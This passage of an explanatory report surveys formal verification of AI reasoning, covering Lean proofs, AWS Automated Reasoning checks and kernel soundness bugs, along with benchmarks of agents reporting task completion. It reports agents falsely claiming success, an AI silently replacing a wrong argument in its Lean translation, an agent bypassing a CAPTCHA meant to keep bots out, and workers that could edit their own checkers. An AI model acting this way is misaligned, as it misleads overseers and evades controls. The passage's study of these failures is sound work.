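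Hu and colleagues trained Llama on LogicTrack's records of failed steps followed by verified corrections, so that it could backtrack without a solver. Its average accuracy rose from 55% to 68%, but about 43% of its steps were unverified, about the same share as before training. When the solver checked each step, 19% of the untrained model's steps were unverified and its accuracy was 57%.

In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) deal with irrelevant steps by tracing which conclusions the final answer depends on. During training, a step outside that chain gets no credit for a correct answer. Each step also names the earlier statements it uses, and only statements that have passed the solver's test can support later ones. When the signal from these checks was removed from training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on hard problems fell only from 92.6% to 90.3%, but the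 rate at which its steps passed the strictest logical check fell from 90.2% to 57.7%.

### Explanations of code

The same approach can test a model's explanation of a program. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (September 2025), Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues had agents built on Google's Gemini models read source files and answer questions about them. A language model then turned each explanation into facts in Datalog, a logic programming language, and a Datalog program tested whether those facts supported the answer.

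For the explanation to be correct, two implications must hold:

code → agent's claims

agent's claims → property to verify

Sistla and colleagues checked only the lower one and left the comparison with the code to future work. A "yes" verdict therefore means that the claims would establish the property if they were true.

Their first test used 20 known bugs in which a program read a variable that had never received a value. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations to be valid. The verifier confirmed 18 of these and returned "don't know" for the rest, mainly because the language model left facts out when translating. Combining the facts from five translations raised the number of confirmed explanations to 36, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. No invalid explanation received a "yes". Combining translations carries a risk, because in this test an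 extra fact can only help to complete a proof, and nothing checks that fact against the code.

In the second test, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether two versions of a program were equivalent. It was wrong about eight of 20 pairs, and the verifier caught six of these errors. In one case, the agent had assumed that the functions `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` always give opposite results. The verifier treats functions with different names as behaving differently, so it rejected the claim. This caution also led it to reject three correct answers, including one about a `switch` statement rewritten as an equivalent series of `if` statements.

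### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS has sold a service of this kind since August 2025. Automated Reasoning checks compare a model's response with an organisation's written policy, such as a staff handbook. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains, the service first turns the document into variables and rules. One example reads:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

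This means a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave. A report links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how fully and accurately the rules represent the document. The customer can then correct the rules, test them on sample questions and save a fixed version for use.

Several language models independently translate each question and answer into premises and claims. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations agree in meaning, and the customer sets the minimum score. A solver then tests the claims against the rules. The examples below use the parental-leave rule where it applies.

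| Result | Meaning | Example or cause |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises prove the translated claims | A full-time employee with 18 months of service hears "You are eligible" |
| INVALID | The claims contradict the rules | The same employee hears "You are not eligible" |
| SATISFIABLE | The claims could be true or false, depending on facts not given | An employee with 18 months of service, who may or may not be full-time, hears "You are eligible" |
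| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | "I'm full-time and also part-time" |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few of the translations agree | Some models record "2 years" as 24 months and others as 2 |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds what the service can process | A long text, or rules with exponents |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the input has no translation | The text mentions something for which the policy has no variable |

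AWS advises customers to show VALID responses and to rewrite or block INVALID ones. For SATISFIABLE responses, it suggests adding the missing condition, asking the user about it, or showing the response with a caveat. The service only reports results, so the customer's own software has to act on them.

The results depend on what the rules leave out. Suppose a full-time employee with eight months of service is told "You are eligible". The result is SATISFIABLE because the rule only sets a condition that makes someone eligible and doesn't exclude anyone, though a reader of the rule would probably call the answer wrong. The result would be INVALID if the policy also had a rule that employees with 12 months of service or less are not eligible.

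A VALID result also covers only the parts of a response that the service translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the claim may be VALID. The service lists untranslated text separately and adds a NO_TRANSLATIONS finding, but AWS does not include NO_TRANSLATIONS in its published order for choosing the worst finding as the overall result. Software that reads only the overall result could therefore present an unchecked claim as valid.

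### What "up to 99%" covers

AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define verification accuracy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) makes a narrower claim of up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". AWS researchers Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) give the most precise version in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They report soundness above 99%, meaning that the system almost never labels a statement valid when it isn't.

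This figure doesn't show how many correct responses receive a VALID result. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the system labels 180 of these and one of the 100 wrong ones VALID. More than 99% of the VALID results are then right, but 720 correct responses receive some other result. Raising the confidence threshold reduces translation errors but leaves more responses without a definite verdict.

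The figure also doesn't measure whether the policy is right, and it doesn't cover text that the service didn't translate. AWS describes the solver's part as mathematically sound and warns that the translation may contain errors.

### Mistranslated and invented premises

Suppose a document says that children under 21 qualify, but a language model translates this as age ≤ 21. The solver will then prove that a 21-year-old qualifies, and the inference is valid even though the document doesn't support the conclusion. A premise the model invents has the same effect.

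AWS guards against mistranslation mainly by checking whether several models agree, and a person also reviews the rules. Agreement catches errors that only some of the models make. If a variable is measured in months but its description doesn't say so, every model might record "2 years" as 2, and the confidence score would be 1.0. AWS therefore calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

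VeriCoT lists its premises in plain language so that a reader can reject a bad one, and it can also use a language model to judge them. The model judged only 83.9% of the common-sense premises on SARA acceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that either the premises or the original reasoning is correct. LogicTrack prompts the model not to use the explanation to fill logical gaps, but relies on the lenient judge to enforce this.

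For code, Sistla and colleagues suggest extracting the facts from the program itself with a tool such as CodeQL, which analyses source code without running it. An agent's false claim about the code would then fail before it could support a conclusion.

The training method of Zhang and colleagues largely avoids translation because every premise in its problems comes in both English and formal logic. Someone has to write those formulas first, and the researchers acknowledge that such problems leave out much of the ambiguity and unstated background knowledge of ordinary language.

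## Mathematics checked in Lean, and what the check leaves open

A solver such as Z3 determines whether a conclusion follows without being given a proof, whereas a proof checker takes a complete proof and tests whether every part is valid. Lean, the language interwhen uses to verify some of its checkers, is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Taylor uses it mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

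### A statement, a proof and a kernel

Here is a complete Lean theorem:

`theorem add_swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The text before `:=` is the statement, that a + b = b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The text after it is the proof, which here only uses an existing theorem. A small program called the kernel checks whether the proof establishes exactly this statement. If the proof used a theorem about multiplication instead, the kernel would reject it.

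Longer proofs use commands called tactics. Lean keeps a proof state, which lists the available assumptions and the remaining goals, and each tactic changes it. In a proof that n² + n is even, for example, a tactic can split the goal into two, one for even n and one for odd n. When no goals remain, the proof is complete and the kernel checks it, so a faulty tactic can't produce a false theorem unless the kernel is faulty too.

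The kernel doesn't test whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post's Lean version is `n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` for all natural numbers a, b, c and n. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition because the statement is well formed. Requiring a, b and c to be positive would correct it.

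Someone trying to prove the statement would notice this mistake, because no valid proof exists. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is harder to notice. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) constructs an example. A text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so r is undefined. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation therefore gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

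### Safe and its four outcomes

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, June 2025) used Lean to check ordinary written solutions one step at a time. In its system, also called Safe, GPT-4o translates each step into a theorem that assumes what the solution had established before the step and concludes what the step claims. For a step from 2x + 3 > 7 to x > 2, the theorem assumes the first inequality and concludes the second. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, then tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem, and Lean checks each attempt. Each step has one of four outcomes.

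| Outcome | Typical reason |
|---|---|
| No check needed | The step only repeats or summarises earlier ones |
| Translation failed | The step is hard to express in Lean, or the model's code is faulty |
| Translated and proved | Lean accepted a proof of the translated step |
| Translated but not proved | The step is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the prover failed to find a proof |

The last outcome doesn't show that a step is false. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to turn the sequence of outcomes for a solution into a score. Safe combines this score with one from a process reward model and picks the highest-scoring of five solutions. Lean has checked the individual proofs, but the choice among solutions still depends on a statistical estimate.

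The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 49.1% | 76.9% |
| Most common answer among five | 50.5% | 78.9% |
| Lean outcomes alone | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| Best process reward model alone | 58.1% | 79.8% |
| Best pair of learned reward models | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Safe | 60.0% | 80.4% |
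| At least one of the five is right | 70.8% | 87.8% |

Some of Safe's advantage over a single reward model comes from combining two scores. Safe, which uses Lean outcomes for one of those scores, beat the best pair of reward models by 0.4 points for Llama (two problems out of 500), 0.6 points for GPT-4o (three problems), and 2.3 points for DeepSeek-Math, a weaker model. Checking a step took roughly four to eight times as many model calls as scoring it with a process reward model.

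Liu and colleagues also published 30,809 translated steps from Llama's solutions. The prover found proofs for 81.2% of them, and for 72.3% of those about geometry. These percentages don't measure the share of steps that were correct, because the prover can fail to prove a correct step or can prove a mistranslation of an incorrect one.

### Asking a small model for whole Lean proofs

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (March 2026) reported in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* that models rarely produced usable checks when they had to write the Lean proof as well as solve the problem. They asked two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to write Lean code after each reasoning step, and only a small fraction of the code compiled. The code that did compile relied heavily on general-purpose tactics such as `simp`, which simplifies expressions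 automatically, and often didn't match the written reasoning.

Their method, PRoSFI, requires less from the model. For each step, the model writes an identifier, the earlier statements the step depends on, a conclusion in formal logic and the rule it used. A separate prover tests whether the conclusion follows from those statements. During training, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails. Chen and colleagues note that the full reward doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because the formal conclusions may leave out part of the written text.

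The failure with whole proofs applies to small models. Larger models wrote Lean proofs of research mathematics in 2026, and Taylor writes that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now use one to check their own results. The mismatch between code and prose is still a problem for large models.

### FaithSieve and proof-state changes

A prover can miss an error in a written proof by reaching the conclusion another way. Suppose the written proof starts from x² = 4, concludes that x = 2, and then concludes that x⁴ = 16. The first step is wrong because x could be −2, but x² = 4 does imply x⁴ = 16. A Lean proof that goes directly from the first statement to the last would succeed without testing the faulty step.

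To prevent this, *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) splits written proofs into small changes between proof states. A language model writes down the assumptions and goal before and after each change. The kind of change determines what needs checking. If the proof introduces a new fact, the fact must follow from the assumptions. If it splits into cases, the cases must cover every possibility. If it replaces the goal, the new goal must imply the old one.

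FaithSieve sends only the more suspicious changes for detailed checking, on average about five of the 16 in a proof. A computer algebra program tests pure arithmetic. For anything else, a language model writes a Lean statement, and a second check scores how faithful it is to the original:

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall

Each part is scored between 0 and 1. If the Lean statement keeps only one of two premises but has the right conclusion, the premises might score 0.5 and the conclusion 1. With an overall score of 0.9, faithfulness is then about 0.64. Some faults, such as reversing an implication, lead to rejection whatever the total.

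If the statement passes, a prover has up to ten minutes to try to prove it. For a change that looks wrong, the prover instead uses that time to try to prove the statement's negation or find a counterexample. The result is "passed", "refuted" or "inconclusive". A failed search counts as inconclusive, so an unproved step is not treated as wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-style problems with proofs by GPT-4o. Experts had marked the first wrong step in each faulty proof. The table shows how often each version found that step or correctly accepted a valid proof.

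| Version, using GPT-5.4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 72.29% |
| Small changes reviewed in prose, without Lean | 73.43% |
| Full system | 81.43% |
| Full system with a looser faithfulness test | 70.86% |
| Full system without splitting steps into changes | 60.86% |

With the looser test, the system did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 alone. Formal proofs can therefore make a judge less accurate if they prove the wrong statements.

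Even the stricter test accepted most unfaithful statements. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 20 unfaithful, of which the test had accepted 13. Some of these were trivially true, while others added assumptions to the original or weakened its conclusion. The test also rejected ten faithful statements. In this sample, it raised the share of faithful statements only slightly, from about 85% to 89%.

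### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that an unreleased model had produced. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the papers form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified at release. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

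*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October. The Xena post attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the withdrawn papers came with Lean code.

Published counts of how much of the release has Lean code seem to conflict because they use different units.

| Source | What it counts | Share or number given | Approximate total |
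|---|---|---|---|
| Xena Project | Papers with some Lean code | 45% of 722 | 325 |
| Xena Project | Theorems with Lean code | 290 | 290 |
| Leech and colleagues | Problems with a complete Lean certificate | 42% of 372 | 156 |

The last total is much smaller because a problem often has more than one paper. The gap between 325 and 290 may exist because some papers share a theorem, or because 45% is a rough figure.

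For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't state or prove the paper's main theorem. That is about one in eight, whether the total is 290 or 325. Therefore, at most 250 to 290 papers, or 35% to 40% of the release, have code that states their main result.

Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, without any of the restrictions of earlier partial results. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena Project calls this an impressive achievement, but the corollary is not the conjecture.

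The "Lean" badge in *OpenAI Math Collection* appears beside any family with a formalisation. A label like this could give readers the impression that the code proves the main theorem of every paper, which OpenAI didn't claim. They might then trust an unchecked main theorem because a corollary was checked. Some of the formalisations also seem to have been incomplete when OpenAI published them.

### Questions to ask about a Lean proof

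The Xena post recommends four questions before anyone calls a theorem correct because Lean checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, in which a small website tests its own Lean files, summarises them as follows:

1. Does the Lean statement match the written one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

Answering the first question can take a lot of reading. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post reports that its author hadn't met anyone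 who claimed to have checked the most complicated of these definitions carefully.

The post argues that the best evidence for this statement is that Axiom's code proves it. Most random errors in a long list of groups would make the theorem false, and a false theorem has no valid proof. This reasoning is less useful for errors that make a theorem weaker or trivially true.

Translation errors can affect a whole project. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 checked declarations. For one book, it reported translating 56% of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who went through that book's translation and couldn't find one statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

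Compiling the code can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question matters because Lean accepts axioms without proof. A file could declare the conclusion as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean's `sorry` keyword has a similar effect, since it stands in for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals both. Ordinary mathematics in Lean usually needs at most three standard axioms.

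Artificial Wasteland checked 26 of its own files against the four questions. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's web pages claimed more than the files proved. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an additional standard axiom. The site has since corrected these problems.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats the meaning of a statement separately from its proof. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit faults in the system, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For an honest proof, the check marks in Lean's editor are usually enough. The manual's stronger tests are listing the axioms, rechecking the compiled proof with a separate program, and using a tool called Comparator with external checkers.

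Comparator takes a trusted "challenge" file containing the theorem statement and a "solution" file containing the proof. The solution can't replace the theorem with an easier one, because it has to prove the statement in the challenge file. A person still has to check that statement. A configuration shown on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, permits only the three standard axioms and can also run a second kernel, nanoda.

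### A false proof that passed

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but the proof relied on a bug in the kernel.

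Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", which should have no proof. Anyone who can prove "False" in Lean can prove every other statement. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report, according to a 1 August postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The recommended safeguards were not enough. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator. Nanoda didn't have this bug but had another, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Openwall (2026), a security report of 2 August, confirms that both checkers accepted the false disproof. Acceptance by two kernels is much stronger evidence against accidental errors than acceptance by one, but an AI system or a person can search for a weakness in each.

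The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, lists fixes for three more soundness problems that AI testing had uncovered. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, added the following month, that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it is consistent, meaning that it can't accept a proof of "False". Claude models wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision. Con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

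The consistency proof rules out mistakes in con-leche's own code, but it depends on the official kernel, which checked the proof, and on the consistency of set theory. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. To reduce that risk, the developers translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the new version follows the same algorithm, so a false proof would have to get past two different compilers.

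### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that a solution can break down after a finite time even when the initial conditions and the outside force are smooth. It published a written proof and about 230,000 lines of Lean code. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code's repository, states the result for fluid filling all of space and for fluid in a repeating box. In both cases, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial conditions and forces for which no smooth solution lasts forever. For fluid filling all of space, the theorem applies only to solutions whose kinetic energy stays bounded.

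Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but argue that it doesn't show the written proof is correct. They distinguish two tasks. In the first, an AI system has a correct Lean statement and a written proof, and revises its code until Lean accepts some proof of the statement. In the second, it must translate every definition, intermediate result and argument faithfully. Success at the first task is no evidence of success at the second, because the system can repair or replace a written argument without reporting the change.

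They demonstrate this with a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra, an OpenAI model, to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance shows that the claim is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

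Their first example from the Navier–Stokes paper concerns an equation Nφ = F on a flat surface that repeats in two directions. N takes a derivative in a fixed direction, F is a given smooth function with average zero, and φ is the solution. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two versions bound φ as follows, where C and K may depend on m:

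written proof: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean code: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound is weaker because it uses one more derivative of F. The written argument for the stronger bound is short. It breaks F into waves, each with a frequency k. Up to constant factors, solving the equation multiplies a wave by at most 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most (1 + |k|)ᵐ. The bound on m + 4 derivatives of F limits the wave's original size to (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. The product is

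(1 + |k|) × (1 + |k|)ᵐ × (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾ = (1 + |k|)⁻³.

In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite because the power is greater than two. The written bound therefore appears to be correct, but the Lean code proves a different bound by summing inverse fourth powers, which requires the extra derivative. This doesn't weaken the final theorem, since F has derivatives of every order.

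The second example comes from a lemma showing that two solutions must have the same velocity. The written proof and the Lean proof both bound a term involving pressure, but the Lean bound also depends on how quickly the difference between the two velocities changes from place to place. The written proof cites a textbook result about a type of integral operator, while the Lean proof instead uses a simpler property of the operator and another inequality. The two bounds are hard to compare, so the Lean proof doesn't confirm the written one.

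Bastounis and colleagues say they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the dispute as being over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but both examples concern estimates inside the proof. In its repository, OpenAI describes the code as "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers, which is accurate for the main theorems but not for every numbered result.

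A reader who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean code, provided that the formal statement is right and the kernels are sound, but anyone who wants to use the written pressure bound in another proof has to check it separately. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts that Lean-checked claims are true but calls this an appeal to authority. He argues that mathematicians should still study a proof until it convinces them.

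Bastounis and colleagues also prove a more general result. No program can determine, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists, even if it could solve the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but not a reliable check of a particular one. Anyone who knows that Lean's natural numbers include zero can find the error in the Fermat example.

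Translating the Lean code back into English wouldn't settle the matter either, because someone would have to compare the new text with both the code and the original proof. An alternative is to publish little prose. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. The note contains hardly any argument that the code could contradict, but mathematicians who want to learn the method have to recover it from the code.

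## Deciding when a task is finished

Lean has an exact test for whether a proof is complete. Agents that write software, control robots or act in simulated homes often have no such test, so a run usually ends when the model marks the task as finished.

Suppose an agent has to turn on a lamp, and reaches its goal when the lamp comes on. The agent says it is finished by submitting a final report. A separate program confirms the result by reading the lamp's state and finding it on. Any of these three events can happen without the others. The agent may switch on the lamp and keep walking around the room, or report success while the lamp is off, and a faulty program may confirm a wrong result.

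### Goals reached but not reported

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) scored whether a model reached the goal separately from whether it reported doing so. It gave results for 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, ranging from clicking on a visible object to moving an obstacle before using an appliance. At each step, the model received one first-person image and a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It could move, look up or down, handle an object or submit a report. It was not told whether an action had worked.

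The report ended the task and gave a status, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off". A program compared this status with the simulator's hidden state and produced two scores:

- World completion (W) is the share of tasks in which the goal holds at the end.
- Benchmark success (B) is the share in which the goal holds and the agent has submitted a matching report.

An honest report of failure therefore earns no credit in either score. The table shows five of the models. The last column includes runs that ended because the model took too many invalid actions.

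| Model | W | B | False report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% | 18.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% | 24.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | about 10% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% | 7.7% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but their benchmark success differed by 19.7 percentage points. InternVL reached the goal in 399 tasks but submitted no report in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around. When the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely reported correctly, each took an average of two steps or fewer after reaching the goal, so the missing reports weren't just slightly late.

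An outside test could have recovered many of these tasks. When Chen and colleagues rescored InternVL's runs as if each had ended with a report of "success", its success rate on the benchmark rose from 17.4% to 29.1%. The same change lowered Gemini's from 56.4% to 45.8%, partly because "success" is the wrong status to report when the task is to determine whether something is open or closed.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem. It submitted a report in 91.7% of the tasks in which it hadn't reached the goal, and 650 of its 1,000 runs ended with a false claim of success. In 88% of those runs, the agent had made no measurable progress, such as moving closer to the target. Across the ten models, this share ranged from 65% to 88%. A model may have misjudged the scene or used the report to end the task, and the records don't show which.

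The gap between W and B is a poor measure of reliability by itself. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was only 4.1 points, mainly because it reached few goals and so had few chances to fail to report one.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether it would help to tell the agent when an object was too far away to handle and when something blocked its path. Gemini's benchmark success rose by 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its benchmark success rose by less than one point, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting. InternVL ran out of steps about as often as before. These results come from one simulator that required a report, and more capable models may behave differently.

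### Claims of success checked by a hidden test

The benchmark *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) compared newer models' claims with an independent verdict. Agents had to control a simulated two-armed robot by calling tools or writing Python programs. The 25 tasks included stacking blocks, opening a microwave and hanging up a mug. Nine combinations of model and agent software each tried every task three times, for a total of 675 attempts.

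An agent could end an attempt by calling `done` with true or false to report whether it had succeeded. A hidden program then checked the final positions of the objects in 21 tasks and, in the other four, whether a required event had happened, such as the robot touching a bell. Stopping in time matters more in the tasks judged by final positions, because an agent that keeps moving can undo its success, for example by knocking over a finished stack.

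The table shows the three best combinations, with 75 attempts each.

| Result | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's software | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Succeeded, and agent claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Attempt failed | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Failed, and agent admitted it | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed, but agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
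| Failed, with no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

These agents almost never reported failure after succeeding, but they were much more likely to report success after failing. GPT-6 Astra was wrong in three of its 57 claims of success (about 5%). Claude Opus 5 was wrong in about 27% of its claims of success in both versions. Across all nine combinations, 74 of 247 claims of success (30%) were wrong, as calculated from the published counts.

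Some of these errors may come from missing information rather than poor judgement. The instructions gave the goal but not the exact thresholds, such as how far the microwave door had to open. An agent could therefore complete the task as it understood the instructions and still fail the hidden test.

Many attempts produced no claim. Claude Sonnet 5 made none in 70 of its 75 attempts, nearly always because it had reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time. Lyu and colleagues count these cases separately, since an agent that runs out of budget has not reported success or failure.

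### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents that write software can run tests before they report success, but someone has to decide what the tests measure. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark in October 2026. None of the agent software showed the model the benchmark's acceptance test, so each model had to create its own.

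The model Kimi K3, running in software called openJiuwen, had 45 failed runs on a set of 63 difficult command-line tasks. Ten of these runs ended without a final report. In the other 35, the agent wrote in its final report that it had verified every requirement. In three of those 35, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed something other than its own work, such as its test program. Its work later failed the benchmark's test on exactly the point it had dismissed.

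One task was to design a chip for an 8-bit game console whose video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent didn't have the reference image, so it built its own model of the console and compared the two outputs. It made real repairs, but a small mismatch remained. The agent then compared frame 40 from the chip with frame 60 from its model, found no mismatch, and reported that the output was pixel-perfect. In the benchmark's test, 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong. In different agent software, Kimi K3 repaired the remaining fault and passed.

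Prompting the model to check again didn't solve the problem. The openJiuwen software prompts the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes. On the console task, the model spent seven more turns rechecking, but it used the same comparison and reached the same conclusion. The prompt appeared in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 tasks and didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues read.

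Agent software also has its own stop conditions, some of which end a run before the agent can repair a mistake. OpenHands, for example, stops a run after the model repeats the same failed action several times. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 had left out a required part of an editing command. Another program, PI, sets no time limit on individual commands, so when Kimi K3 started an image editor that waited for input, the run stayed blocked until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the same mistake caused a timeout after five minutes, which helped the model find the fault and complete the task.

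Sometimes a model should stop and ask a person for help. GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to complete it. In openJiuwen, it then received an automatic message to continue. After the second such message, the model used speech recognition to solve the audio version, and the benchmark gave it full marks. A benchmark that tests only the final result rewards this behaviour over asking the user.

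### A worker, a gate and a budget

The documentation for agent software that DeepSeek released in August 2026 describes completion as "worker self-declaration". *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes an alternative in which the agent's claim to have finished has no effect on whether a task counts as done. The paper is a September 2026 preprint by independent researchers, who also built the software it describes.

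A bounded loop has three parts. The worker is the agent that attempts the task. The gate is a separate checker that examines the resulting files, which the paper calls artefacts. The budget sets the maximum number of attempts and other limits. Each attempt follows these steps:

1. The worker changes the files it is allowed to edit.
2. The software stops the run if any protected file has changed.
3. The gate examines the work without seeing the worker's account of it.
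4. The software records the gate's verdict in a log.
5. If the verdict is "pass", the run ends as "done". If the gate can't judge the work, the run ends as an error. Otherwise, the worker tries again, unless it has used up its attempts or has made no progress for a set number of attempts.

The protected files include the gate's code, its reference data and any settings that determine which tests run. If the worker could edit these, it could replace a difficult test with an easy one or change the settings so that the difficult test never runs. Keeping the checker in the same project as the work isn't enough to protect it, because the worker may be able to edit both.

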